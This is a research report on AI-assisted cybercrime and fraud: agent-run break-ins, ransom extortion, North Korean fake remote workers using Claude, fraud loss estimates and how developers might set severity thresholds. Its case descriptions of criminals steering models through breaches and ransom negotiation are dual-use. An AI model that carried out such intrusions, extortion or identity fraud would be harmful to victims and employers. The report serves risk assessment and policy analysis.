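Each incident also has a grade for the strength of the evidence that attackers used AI. In the 146 "confirmed" cases, the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that attackers used AI, with evidence such as recovered prompts. In the 110 "strong" cases, a credible security firm or agency infers AI use from traces such as coding style. The remaining 33 are "suspected", often based on a single secondary source or the attacker's own claim. The grade does not measure autonomy, so in a confirmed case AI may only have helped a person write messages.

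The trend is hard to interpret because the dataset counts published reports. Security firms have more reason to write up an attack that an agent ran alone than a routine break-in, and interest in such attacks has grown. Of the incidents, 201 have only one independent publisher each. Miessler (2026) acknowledges in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* that the list has gaps and errors. The rise from none to 79 is too large to dismiss as a change in reporting, but the percentages cannot be read as shares of all AI-assisted attacks.

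For extortion, publication bias could also work in the other direction, because victims often pay for silence and successful extortions may therefore be the least likely to become public. The 25 autonomous cases are also not a count of completed extortions. The dataset counts deepfake video calls and fake job applicants as cyberattacks, and its autonomy label describes how much of the attack the AI ran, which need not include collecting payment.

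### Hackers who supervise agents

In October 2026, Reuters reported on a hacker who had left almost all the work of breaking in to AI. According to the story, which Claims Journal carried as *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), the hacker gave a group of agents fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions. The agents tried more than 1,200 websites and broke into the sites of over 100 companies. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge who watched the campaign through an exposed server, estimated that it cost about $5,000, or $50 per successful break-in.

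Forlini (2026) covered the same case for Fortune in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*. Fortune's introduction to the article described hackers as "AI agent babysitters", which may overstate the hacker's role in this case, since the hacker reportedly had nothing more to do once the agents had started. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, told Forlini that agents can work around the clock for a fraction of what human attackers cost.

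At these prices, one ransom of $75,000, the bottom of the range in the 2025 case, would cover the computing costs of 1,500 break-ins. But a break-in is useful to an extortionist only if it yields data the victim will pay to protect. Reuters could not establish how much data the agents had taken. The farm equipment maker Deere had no indication that the agents had reached sensitive information, and the appliance company SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support material. Reuters reported no ransom demands.

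More experienced criminals seem to keep a larger role for themselves. The security firm Gambit found that Russian-speaking extortionists had used Cursor, an AI coding tool, to break into seven organisations. In *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says*, eSecurity Planet interprets the findings as evidence that agents save skilled attackers time, but not yet as evidence that agents replace them.

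### Turning access into money

*Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026), a Lawfare newsletter, provides the clearest evidence that extortion is harder to automate than hacking. It describes hackers who broke in easily with AI but struggled to profit, whereas established gangs already knew how to get paid.

| Operation | What AI did | What is known about the money |
|---|---|---|
| A lone hacker who breached nine Mexican government agencies | Helped with the break-ins | The hacker struggled to turn access into cash |
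| An individual in Ethiopia who breached at least 14 companies | Partly automated the attacks | The hacker struggled to turn access into cash |
| JADEPUFFER, which the security firm Sysdig called a complete AI-run extortion | Broke in, locked the files and left a ransom note | The note gave unusable payment details |
| The INC and Lynx ransomware groups | Supplied their extortion campaigns with more break-ins | The gangs are making up for fewer victims paying |
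| FulcrumSec, a data extortion group | Analysed stolen data to support its demands | Some victims have paid the group |
| DragonForce, a ransomware group | Probably helped put pressure on victims in negotiations | Some victims have paid the group |

The Ethiopian case shows that breaching companies can now require little skill. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that researchers recovered more than 1,000 of the attacker's agent sessions and found that he often gave vague instructions and let Claude work out the rest. The agents could make up for his lack of hacking skill, but he still struggled to make money from what they found.

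JADEPUFFER failed in a different way. It locked the victim's files without keeping the keys, so nobody could have restored them even after a payment. The payment address in its ransom note was an example from bitcoin's documentation. An analyst at the security firm Expel said in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) that the model may have hallucinated the address. These mistakes are weak evidence that collection will stay difficult, because a criminal could correct both in minutes, and newer models may not make them.

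A reputation is harder to supply. A company that pays to keep its data private has to believe that the criminals will keep their promise, and an established gang can point to earlier victims for whom it did. A newcomer has no such record, even if it has stolen a hundred databases and its agents write well.

FulcrumSec uses AI to get more from each victim. It says it has breached 25 organisations, using simple methods that needed no AI. After taking about 700,000 files from the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, including private AI models, it used a team of agents to analyse the models and claimed that the stolen material could save a competitor three to five years. Its opening demand was $25 million, 50 times the top of the usual range of demands in the 2025 case. The group also puts pressure on victims by giving journalists and researchers polished reports on what it has stolen. Most of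 these details come from the criminals, who have reason to exaggerate, and Uren does not report that Novo Nordisk paid.

By October 2025, researchers had seen hackers use AI chatbots to negotiate ransoms, according to Axios' *AI ransomware attacks are coming* (2025). In *The Generational Shift in Cyber Extortion*, published by the insurer Brit, an expert describes bots that negotiate in formulaic language and percentages. Victims could get sizeable discounts from one bot until the criminals adjusted it. This is one expert's account, and a program that offers fixed discounts needs little intelligence. Still, it suggests that bots may soon take over routine haggling, even if people still decide how low a bot may go.

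### The gang that was too busy to collect

On 1 December 2026, TechRadar claimed in the headline of *'We are too busy currently'* that hackers were launching so many AI-based attacks that they had no time to collect ransoms. If true, this would be direct evidence that human labour still limits ransom collection. TechRadar took the claim from a Reuters story by Raphael Satter, which BNN Bloomberg had carried the day before as *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026).

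Guy Segal, chief executive of the Israeli security company Sygnia, described an American firm that had agreed to pay a ransomware gang. When the firm tried to send the money, the gang replied that it was too busy and asked the firm to "wait patiently" (*Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*, full Reuters text in Claims Journal, 2026).

This seems to be the same firm that Sygnia had turned away on 29 October for lack of staff. If so, Segal may have heard about the reply second-hand. The gang is not identified, and nothing in the story shows that it used AI. The gang could also have claimed to be busy to hide technical trouble or internal disputes. The anecdote is consistent with the idea that gangs can now break into more companies than they can deal with, but it is not enough evidence for a claim about hackers in general.

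Reuters' wider survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms gives some indirect support. Most reported large increases in breaches in October, many of them between 30% and 100%. Rapid7 recorded 41% more incidents than a year earlier but no increase in severe ones, while Sophos and Huntress saw no increase in incidents. Minor break-ins would increase faster than serious ones if gangs lacked the people to follow them up, or if agents were mainly finding easy targets with little worth stealing. The survey counted incidents rather than ransoms, and its results cannot separate these explanations.

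### What an extortion threshold would add

Criminals can also avoid the negotiation by stealing money directly. In November, India's computer emergency agency warned that AI-assisted attackers had triggered unauthorised payments through financial firms' ordinary approval systems, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). In one campaign, AI tools cut the time between the break-in and its final impact from days to a few hours. The agency did not say how much money the attackers took in the latest incidents or who received it.

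The largest theft in the Reuters story, $6 billion that hackers took from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October, also involved no reported ransom. That single event was six times California's threshold. Reuters mentions it alongside breaches attributed to AI tools, but does not say how much of it AI carried out. Criminals who steal money directly still have to launder it, but they don't have to value files or persuade anyone to pay. Hacking is the hard part of direct theft, so a cyber threshold would already cover a model that could do it. A separate extortion threshold would therefore add less the more criminals prefer direct theft.

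FulcrumSec is the best argument for a separate threshold for fraud and extortion. A model that can't hack could still do everything the group wants from AI, so a developer could rate it safe under a cyber threshold while it helped criminals demand millions. The criminals' requests might not look suspicious either, because summarising a company's files and estimating their commercial value are ordinary office tasks.

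For the same reason, a threshold based on those tasks would be too easy to cross. Claude could already value stolen data and write demands in 2025, and a gang refused by one model could use another, so a new model might add little. A threshold for negotiating and collecting payment without human help would distinguish better between models, since none of these cases shows an agent doing both. A model that crossed it would probably be less useful to FulcrumSec, which already knows how to get paid, than to the lone hackers who can now break into dozens of companies but have not worked out how to make money from it.

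## Fraudulent remote workers: a scheme that AI assists and people still staff

A fraudulent remote worker collects a monthly salary from the victim, so he does not have to bargain for money as an extortionist does. North Korea runs the best-documented scheme of this kind. United Nations sanctions forbid other countries to let North Koreans earn income on their territory, so North Korean programmers pose as people of other nationalities and take remote jobs, mostly in software. Most work from China, and some from North Korea.

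The fullest public account of the North Korean (DPRK) scheme is *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, which represents 11 governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) calls it one of the most comprehensive overviews of North Korea's cyber activity.

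### From a false identity to a salary

The worker first needs an identity that an employer will accept. Some workers mix stolen and invented personal details and add a computer-generated face. Others rent or buy accounts that a real person has already verified. Brokers, many of them in Ukraine, sell a package of such accounts, often with access to a local laptop, for an average of $120 to $160. Microsoft (2026) reported in March that the workers used AI to create plausible names, match invented careers to job advertisements and put their own faces into stolen identity documents.

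They then apply to companies directly or look for work on freelance platforms. Google's security firm Mandiant, which contributed to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's report, found one worker running at least 12 personas in late 2024 and using some of them as references for others. Anthropic found in 2025 that operators used Claude to tailor applications, rehearse interviews and get help during live coding tests. Microsoft saw workers disguise their accents with voice-changing software. Even with this help, a person still has to do the interview.

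Once hired, the worker has to appear to be in the right country. The employer sends a laptop to an address there, where a paid helper keeps it running and lets the worker control it from abroad. Prosecutors call a home full of these machines a "laptop farm".

AI seems to help most with the job itself. About 80% of the Claude use that Anthropic linked to the scheme was consistent with workers who already had jobs. They asked for code, debugging help and replies to colleagues. In one example that Anthropic reconstructed, the user asks what a smiley face meant. Anthropic concluded that the operators appeared unable to write basic code or communicate professionally without AI. If so, AI has removed a bottleneck, because North Korea used to train these workers for years at its best universities.

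The evidence for that conclusion is limited. Anthropic could see what people asked Claude but not what they could have done without it, and skilled programmers also give AI simple tasks. Anthropic relied on public reporting when it said the operators held jobs at Fortune 500 companies. OpenAI's February 2025 findings, which the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team summarises, add little evidence either way because they concern North Korean hackers who used ChatGPT to debug code and research cryptocurrency.

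Finally, the employer pays the salary into an account under the false name or into a helper's account, and the money then moves through other people's accounts or cryptocurrency. The worker may keep as little as 5% to 10%, with the rest going to managers, partners and government bodies. Neither Anthropic's 2025 case study nor Microsoft's March report describes AI handling this stage.

### How many workers and how much money

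The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team estimates that North Korea earned $350 million to $800 million from these workers in 2024, slightly less than the year before. It estimates that 1,000 to 2,000 of them were abroad in early 2025 and 450 to 1,200 were in North Korea, and calls these figures conservative. In 2023, a United Nations panel estimated 3,000 to 10,000 abroad. Some workers have since gone home, but the team says the estimates also vary widely because the workers are hard to count.

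The estimates of revenue and worker numbers are hard to reconcile. Workers abroad earn about $10,000 a month on average. At that rate, 1,450 to 3,200 workers would bring in $174 million to $384 million a year, which only just reaches the bottom of the revenue range. To earn $800 million, even 3,200 workers would have to average nearly $21,000 a month. The $800 million figure is still possible, since a few workers earn up to $100,000 a month and the true number of workers may be higher. But both estimates rest on unpublished government information that outsiders can't check.

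Court cases provide firmer figures for small parts of the scheme. The best-known case is Christina Chapman's, who ran a laptop farm at her home in Arizona. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* covers a similar case against Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang. Its *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme* covers Oleksandr Didenko, a broker who sold stolen identities. Daily Security Review's *Two Americans Jailed for Running North Korean IT Worker Laptop Farms* gives combined figures for Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince, whom courts sentenced separately.

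| Helpers | Employers deceived | Stolen identities | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | More than 300 | More than 70 | More than $17 million in revenue |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | More than 100 | At least 80 | More than $5 million in revenue |
| Oleksandr Didenko | 40 | Number not given | Agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million |
| Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince | Number not given | Number not given | $1.2 million in wages |

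The revenue and wages in these cases come to about $23 million over several years, a small fraction of even the lowest estimate for 2024 alone. The gap doesn't show that the estimate is too high, because prosecutors find only some of the helpers. In one set of coordinated actions, the Justice Department reported searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states.

### What "end-to-end" would mean for a job

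Coding agents can now do much of the programming without help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group whose agents kept looking for software flaws while the operators were away. Many of the jobs that North Koreans take, such as building web pages, require less skill than finding software flaws.

Doing the job itself made up 80% of the Claude use. If it also took up 80% of an operator's time, an agent that did all of it would let the operator hold five times as many jobs (1 ÷ 0.2). This is a rough estimate, because the share of Claude use doesn't measure working hours. Each extra job would also need its own identity check, video interviews, an address for the laptop and an account for the pay.

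Those tasks require a face, an address or a legal identity more than skill. Criminals have begun to automate some identity checks. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking criminal whose bots opened accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, passed verification and stored the accounts for later use. Fooling an employer is harder than passing a website's identity check, because colleagues may expect to see the same person on video every week and someone has to be at the address to receive the laptop.

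Freelance work avoids some of these obstacles. A freelancer may never receive a company laptop or appear on video, so an agent with a purchased account could in principle bid for a project, deliver it and collect the fee. A human broker would have supplied the account, which rules out end-to-end autonomy on a strict definition. However, a hacking agent can be autonomous even if it runs on a rented server, so a more sensible test is whether the operator has to do anything after starting the agent. On that test, freelance fraud could become autonomous well before salaried fraud does.

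None of three sources (Microsoft's March report, the monitoring team's account of the scheme, and Anthropic's 2025 case study) describes an agent holding a job under a false identity. Microsoft had seen criminals and state hackers experiment with agents but not use them on a large scale. It attributed the limited use mainly to poor reliability and operational constraints. *AI Hacking Incidents* classifies its fake-worker cases from 2024 and early 2025, including one at the security training company KnowBe4, as AI assisting a person. This evidence is months or years old, and agents have improved since. An employer would have little reason to investigate a remote worker who did the job well, so the first fully automated case could go unnoticed for some time.

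Some cyber thresholds do not require autonomy. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), Amazon defines its threshold by how much a model helps a moderately skilled attacker, and Microsoft by how much it helps one of low to medium skill. The paper also cites the North Korean scheme as a case of AI reducing the expertise an operation requires. If Anthropic was right about the operators' lack of skill, a similar threshold for remote-work fraud would have been crossed by 2025.

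However, these tasks are ordinary, as they are in valuing stolen files, so any good coding model would cross such a threshold. A threshold for fraudulent remote work would have to be based on the deception, such as passing identity checks and keeping up a false persona on video. AI has so far contributed less to that part of the scheme.

### Salaries compared with the severity bars

Even the highest revenue estimate, $800 million a year, is below California's threshold of $1 billion. That figure combines the income of many teams working for several government bodies, so a court would have to treat the whole national programme as a single incident to count all of it. At that rate, North Korea would need more than 12 years to earn $10 billion, the bottom of the Frontier Model Forum's range, and 250 years to earn $200 billion, roughly where OpenAI's threshold begins.

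Revenue is an imperfect measure of harm, because the employers also received software for their money, and Anthropic says they were satisfied with the work. But employers face further costs once they discover that an employee was an impostor. In the Knoot and Prince cases, they paid $1.2 million in wages and then spent more than $1.5 million on cleanup, according to Daily Security Review.

If employers everywhere spent in the same proportion, the clean-up would cost them roughly $440 million to $1 billion a year on top of the wages. Two cases are a weak basis for this estimate, which is probably too high because employers who never discover the fraud don't pay to clean it up. Even on this estimate, wages and clean-up together would total less than $2 billion a year.

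AI's marginal contribution is even smaller. Chapman's part in the scheme began in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released, and North Korea's revenue fell slightly in 2024, when its workers already had AI tools. Tougher enforcement may have hidden a benefit from AI that year, but there is no good evidence that AI accounts for most of the income.

Automation could make the scheme larger, but the need for helpers would limit its growth. If each job paid $100,000 a year, a network would have to hold 10,000 jobs at once to take in $1 billion a year. Chapman helped workers get jobs at about 300 companies over three years. Even if all her laptops had been in use at once, the network would need at least 33 helpers like her.

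Helpers cost little: Chapman charged $176,850, or about 1% of the revenue, according to Fortune (2025). But they are exposed to arrest in a way that the workers are not. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team reports that when Polish police arrested Didenko in 2024, workers lost jobs at at least two American companies because they could no longer reach the laptops he managed. An AI agent would have lost those jobs too, however good its code, because it would have needed the same laptops.

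### Stolen data, sanctions and weapons

The scheme could cause much more harm through the access workers gain inside a company and through what their earnings fund. In April, Microsoft (2026) warned that fake hires sometimes steal data, extort their employers or enable later attacks. In one case Microsoft investigated, four accounts had connected remote-control devices to company computers, and outsiders used the devices to extract sensitive data. Mandiant also found workers using a dozen personas to seek jobs with defence subcontractors and other suppliers to European governments. A single theft of military designs could matter more than years of salaries, although none of these sources estimates the value of what the workers took.

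This danger fits better under a cyber threshold than a fraud threshold. A fraudulent employee is another way into a company's network, and tests of hacking ability would miss it because the employer grants the access. A developer could add this route to its cyber threat model without setting a threshold for fraud. Doing both would count the same stolen data twice.

Sanctions evasion by itself adds little to the scheme's severity. Every dollar the workers earn breaks the sanctions, but how much harm this does depends on what North Korea does with the money.

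The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team says that the government bodies behind the workers spend at least part of the earnings on developing and producing weapons, and some on construction projects and consumer goods. North Korea makes more from stealing cryptocurrency than from this scheme. Its hackers stole at least $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024, so the workers brought in between 23% and 40% of the combined total. The thefts came to more than $2 billion in 2025, according to the US government statement in Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

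There is a serious argument for counting this harm, because nuclear weapons could kill far more people than any severity threshold requires, and 11 governments have published the connection, so a developer can hardly call it unforeseeable. But nobody can say how much more dangerous another $100 million makes North Korea, or whether it would have found the money elsewhere. The argument for counting it would also apply to anything else that earns the country money, including coal exports.

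A capability threshold is also a poor way to deal with this harm, because testing a model can't show who will use it. An American who secretly had agents do three remote jobs would need the same abilities from the model, but the wages wouldn't fund missiles. The North Korean scheme is dangerous because of who the customer is, and developers can deal with customers through their usage policies, by screening for sanctioned users, closing accounts and sharing what they find. Microsoft says it has already disrupted thousands of accounts linked to fraudulent workers.

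## Whether many small losses add up to a catastrophe

North Korea's whole remote-work scheme probably earns less than $1 billion a year, and most scam operations take far less. AI-run fraud can usually count as catastrophic only through aggregate harm, the sum of many separate losses that are each far below the severity threshold. Whether that sum reaches the threshold depends on how much money victims lose, how much of the loss AI causes, and which losses should be added together.

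### How much people lose

People, most of them Americans, reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Fraud made up $17.7 billion of the total, including $7.2 billion from fake cryptocurrency investments, the category that covers most romance-baiting.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), America's consumer protection agency, keeps a separate database, which shows $15.9 billion in reported fraud losses for 2025 (FTC, *The Rising Scam Economy*, 2026). The FBI passes some of its complaints to the FTC, so adding the two totals would count some losses twice.

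Most victims never report a fraud to any agency. The FTC (2025) therefore estimated the true total for 2024, when people reported about $12.8 billion. It relied on a study that compared the victims in nine FTC court cases with the people who had complained. On average, 2.0% of victims had complained in cases where the typical loss was under $1,000, and 6.7% in cases where it was higher. Dividing the reported losses by these rates gives:

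- losses under $1,000: $154 million ÷ 0.02 ≈ $7.7 billion
- losses of $1,000 or more: $12.6 billion ÷ 0.067 ≈ $188 billion

The total is $195.9 billion. But none of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, and losses of that size make up 93% of the money in the database. If everyone who loses that much reports it, the total falls to $31.3 billion. The sixfold gap comes entirely from uncertainty about how often people report losses that large, and most romance-baiting victims lose that much.

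The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) uses a simpler method. A 2017 government survey found that about 14% of fraud victims reported to law enforcement, so the federation multiplies the FBI's total by 7.1 and gets $148.2 billion. It considers this conservative because some studies find reporting rates of 4% to 5%. Those rates would mean multiplying by 20 to 25, which would put losses at $418 billion to $522 billion, about as much as one estimate for the entire world. A single multiplier is unreliable because it applies the reporting rate of typical victims, who lose little, to a total made up mostly of large losses.

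Estimates of scam losses in Asia have risen quickly. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2024) estimated losses of $18 billion to $37 billion for 2023, and its estimate for 2025 is $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion (Fortune, 2026). Some of the increase comes from adding Australia and New Zealand to the new figure, since the older one covered only victims in East and Southeast Asia (Koroleva, 2026). Even so, Tabla quotes UNODC as attributing the rise to "the dramatic scaling of this criminal economy". Fortune describes the 2025 figure as the takings of gangs based in Southeast Asia, which would be a different quantity because those gangs also steal from people elsewhere. Americans alone reported losing $10 billion to them in 2024 (UN News, 2026).

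A widely repeated figure for global fraud losses in 2025 is $442 billion. INTERPOL introduced it as only "one estimate" and warned that under-reporting makes the cost hard to measure, according to Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion*. People who repeat the figure tend to leave out this caution. The Wilson Center's *A Turning Point in Vienna*, for example, presents it as INTERPOL's finding.

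| Source | Year | What it covers | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | 2025 | Reported internet crime, mostly American | $20.9 billion |
| FTC | 2025 | Reported fraud in the United States | $15.9 billion |
| FTC | 2024 | The same, adjusted for under-reporting | $31.3 billion to $195.9 billion |
| Consumer Federation of America | 2025 | FBI total multiplied by 7.1 | $148.2 billion |
| UNODC, in Fortune | 2025 | East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand | $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion |
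| INTERPOL, in Help Net Security | 2025 | The world | $442 billion |

Agencies also disagree about what to count. *Consumer Protection* (Bagdoyan, 2026), testimony to Congress from its audit office, reports that the American government has no common definition of a scam and no single estimate of the losses. Some totals count the same loss twice. The FBI lists $1.4 billion in losses to "recovery scams", in which criminals offer to retrieve stolen cryptocurrency for a fee, but that figure may include what the victims lost in the original scam.

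### How much of it is due to AI

In 2025, the FBI recorded AI's role in complaints for the first time. It counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of all reported losses. These complaints accounted for 7.3% of losses from investment fraud, 2.4% from extortion, 2.0% from romance scams and 1.0% from business email compromise, in which a criminal impersonates an executive or supplier to redirect a payment.

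These shares are poor measures of how often criminals use AI. The FBI thinks many victims don't realise that AI was involved. A victim can notice a badly synchronised deepfake but can't tell that a model translated a message. Gressel and colleagues asked 34 scam insiders about ChatGPT, and all of them used it in their daily work, so a true share of 2% for romance scams is hard to believe.

On the other hand, AI's involvement in a scam doesn't mean that the scam would have failed without it. A scammer who polishes his messages with ChatGPT might have got the money anyway. Some of the $893 million involved cloned voices and faked videos of celebrities, which criminals can make with specialised tools that a threshold for general-purpose language models would not affect.

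The trend in total losses doesn't show whether AI has increased them either. Losses reported to the FBI grew by about 57% a year from 2020 to 2022, from $4.2 billion to $10.3 billion. ChatGPT came out in 2022, and over the next three years losses grew more slowly, by about 27% a year, reaching $20.9 billion in 2025. AI may have kept growth going after the pandemic pushed it up, but the figures are equally consistent with AI having made little difference.

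INTERPOL (2026) states that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods. Even if that is right, the figure does not measure harm to victims, since lower labour costs can raise profits without increasing victims' losses.

### One model's contribution

The yearly harm from one model can be written as *L × g × s*. *L* is the total lost to fraud without AI's help, *g* is the proportional rise that AI causes, and *s* is the model's share of that rise. Suppose, purely for illustration, that *L* is $500 billion, *g* is 10% and *s* is 30%. The model then causes $15 billion of harm a year:

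$500 billion × 0.10 × 0.30 = $15 billion

This meets the Frontier Model Forum's threshold of tens of billions of dollars but is far below OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions. For the same model to cause $200 billion of harm, AI would have to raise fraud losses by about 133%. If the harm from all models is counted together (*s* = 100%), a 40% rise is enough.

The next table replaces the invented $500 billion with the published estimates and shows how large *g* would have to be to reach each bar, taking the Forum's as $10 billion and OpenAI's as $200 billion. The $1 billion column matches the sum in California's law, although the law also requires the losses to come from a single incident. That sum is also close to the bar in METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for smaller developers. The template suggests "billions of dollars of damage" as one possible definition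 of catastrophe. The published totals already include some losses due to AI, so the results are best read as the further rise that AI would have to cause.

| Losses used for *L* | $1 billion, one model | $10 billion, one model | $200 billion, one model | $200 billion, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, $20.9 billion | 16% | 160% | 3,200% | 960% |
| FTC low estimate, $31.3 billion | 11% | 106% | 2,100% | 640% |
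| UNODC midpoint, $101.2 billion | 3.3% | 33% | 660% | 200% |
| FTC high estimate, $195.9 billion | 1.7% | 17% | 340% | 100% |
| World, $442 billion | 0.8% | 7.5% | 150% | 45% |

*"One model" assumes a 30% share.*

As a rough estimate, if the FBI's 4.3% share held worldwide and none of those losses would have happened without AI, all models together would account for about $19 billion of the $442 billion. A model responsible for 30% of that would account for $5.7 billion, which is more than California's sum and less than the Forum's threshold. A much more generous assumption is that world losses grew by 26% in 2025, as losses reported to the FBI did, and that AI caused all of the growth. All models would then account for $91 billion and the single model for $27 billion, which is still well below OpenAI's threshold.

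Full automation could change *g* a great deal. The Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues described could in principle handle 7.7 times as many victims if AI ran the conversations, a rise of 670%. If the losses estimated by UNODC grew that much, one model with a 30% share would cause about $203 billion of harm a year, just over OpenAI's threshold. But gangs might not be able to launder that much more money, and they would need enough people with savings who had not yet learned to be suspicious. Growth on that scale is conceivable over some years, but there is no sign in the current figures that it has begun.

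The effect on total losses also depends on which scams multiply. Cheap automation makes small sums worth stealing, but they make up little of the reported total. Losses under $1,000 accounted for $154 million of the losses reported to the FTC for 2024, so doubling them would have raised that total by about 1%. After the adjustment for under-reporting, doubling them would add 4% to the high estimate and 25% to the low one. To cause harm on the scale of the higher bars, AI would probably have to increase the number of people who lose $10,000 or more.

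Nobody has measured *s*, and the 30% is a guess chosen for convenience. It is also a share of the blame, which can differ from a model's marginal contribution, the harm that would not have happened without that model. If three equally good models each serve a third of the scammers, each has a share of 33%, but removing one might prevent almost no fraud because its users would switch to the others. By contrast, the first model able to run a whole scam would account for close to 100% of the new fraud until a rival caught up.

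### The unit of counting

The same crimes can look trivial or catastrophic depending on the unit.

| Unit | Example | Amount | Highest bar the amount reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One victim | Average loss per complaint to the FBI | $20,699 | None |
| One campaign | An investment-training scheme that the FTC is suing, called IM Mastery Academy | More than $1 billion, allegedly | The sum in California's law |
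| One criminal group | Bitcoin that American prosecutors sought from the founder of a Cambodian scam network | About $15 billion | Frontier Model Forum |
| One model, one year | 30% of the AI-related share of world losses | $5.7 billion | METR's example |
| All models, one year | The AI-related share of world losses | $19 billion | Frontier Model Forum |
| The whole industry, one year | World losses | $442 billion | OpenAI |

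The campaign and the criminal group in the table did not depend on AI agents, and both accumulated their money over several years. They show that one organisation can take billions of dollars, but they provide little evidence about AI.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm has no time limit, and at $19 billion a year, losses from all models together would pass $200 billion in under 11 years. But no single model is likely to be in wide use for that long. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. Counting each model's losses separately therefore divides a continuous harm into amounts that may each be too small to count as severe.

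A capability threshold informs a decision about a model, which is a good reason to add up losses by model, across all the gangs that use it. Counting by victim or gang hides the combined effect of that decision, while counting the whole industry's losses attributes to the model hundreds of billions of dollars in fraud that would have happened anyway. The fairest count would include all the extra harm from a model for as long as people use it. It would also assess models with similar abilities as a group, so that no model's harm is discounted merely because similar models exist.

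Supporters of a fraud threshold can point out that reported losses from hacking are much smaller than those from fraud. The FBI received reports of $518 million in losses from its five categories of cyber threat, which include ransomware and data breaches, compared with $17.7 billion from fraud. The cyber figure is certainly too low, since the FBI notes that its ransomware losses usually leave out lost business and repairs, and that some victims report no loss at all. But missing costs can't easily explain the whole 34-to-1 gap, so the case for singling out hacking has to depend on the chance of a few enormous attacks.

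### Whether stolen money is a loss to society

An economist could object that adding up victims' losses greatly exaggerates the harm to society, because theft is largely a transfer. When a scammer steals $50,000, the money still exists and someone else has it, whereas a house destroyed by an earthquake is gone. On this view, the cost to society is the effort criminals put into stealing and everyone else puts into preventing it, plus the honest business that never happens because people have stopped trusting strangers. If this cost were a fifth of the money stolen, the $19 billion attributed to all models would shrink to less than $4 billion.

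The thief's gain may offset very little of the victim's loss, because a dollar is worth more to some people than to others. Economists often assume that welfare depends on the logarithm of wealth, so that losing half of one's money lowers welfare by the same amount however much one has. Under this assumption, a pensioner who loses $50,000 out of $100,000 has a welfare loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. A gang leader with $100 million who receives the money gains about 0.0005, less than a thousandth as much. Many people would add that a thief's enjoyment of stolen money should not count at all.

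Governments also have reason to care where the money goes. Money sent from Ohio to a scam compound in Cambodia is a loss to the United States, and INTERPOL reports that terrorist groups in parts of Africa have used fraud to raise funds.

California's law counts "loss of" property as well as damage to it, so stolen savings clearly qualify. OpenAI refers to economic damage, which leaves more room for the objection that theft only transfers money. But a ransom paid to hackers is a transfer too, so a developer that excluded stolen savings would have to exclude ransoms from its cyber threat model and count only the disruption and repairs.

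Wasted effort alone is a poor measure of the harm of AI-run fraud. If agents replace thousands of workers, each theft uses fewer resources, and fraud becomes closer to a pure transfer. By that measure, this would be an improvement even if victims lost more.

### Deaths, trauma and forced labour

Money lost is a particularly bad measure of the harm done by some crimes. In sextortion, a criminal threatens to publish sexual images of the victim. The FBI received more than 75,000 reports of it in 2025. People under 20 made 11,316 of those reports and lost a total of $1.3 million, or about $115 each, which does not reflect the fear and shame that the FBI describes. According to INTERPOL, criminals now include sextortion in romance and investment scams, often with AI-generated content.

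People also die because of fraud. INTERPOL's secretary general, Valdecy Urquiza, said so in March but gave no number, and the deaths can't be estimated without a rate. As an illustration, if one in 1,000 of the 452,868 people who reported online fraud to the FBI in 2025 had killed themselves because of it, there would have been about 450 deaths. Applying the FBI's 4.3% AI share would leave about 20. The worldwide figure could be many times higher, but it would have to be very high for one model's share to reach the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition.

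Trauma could matter much more, because OpenAI's definition also includes grave injuries. In 2025, 12,444 people aged 60 or over told the FBI that they had lost more than $100,000. If despair at losing one's retirement savings counts as a grave injury, fraud as a whole easily causes thousands of them, though one model's contribution might not reach that number. Most readers would probably take "grave injury" to mean bodily injury. A developer that included psychological harm would need a test for how severe and lasting it must be, or almost any widespread misfortune would qualify.

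The people forced to run scams are also victims. UNICRI (2026), a United Nations institute for research on crime and justice, puts the number of people in scam compounds at 300,000 or more. Many were trafficked. If their suffering counts as part of the harm of fraud, AI might reduce that part of the harm. If agents took over the conversational work everywhere, and that work occupied 87% of the people in compounds, as it did in the Myanmar division, gangs would no longer need about 260,000 of them.

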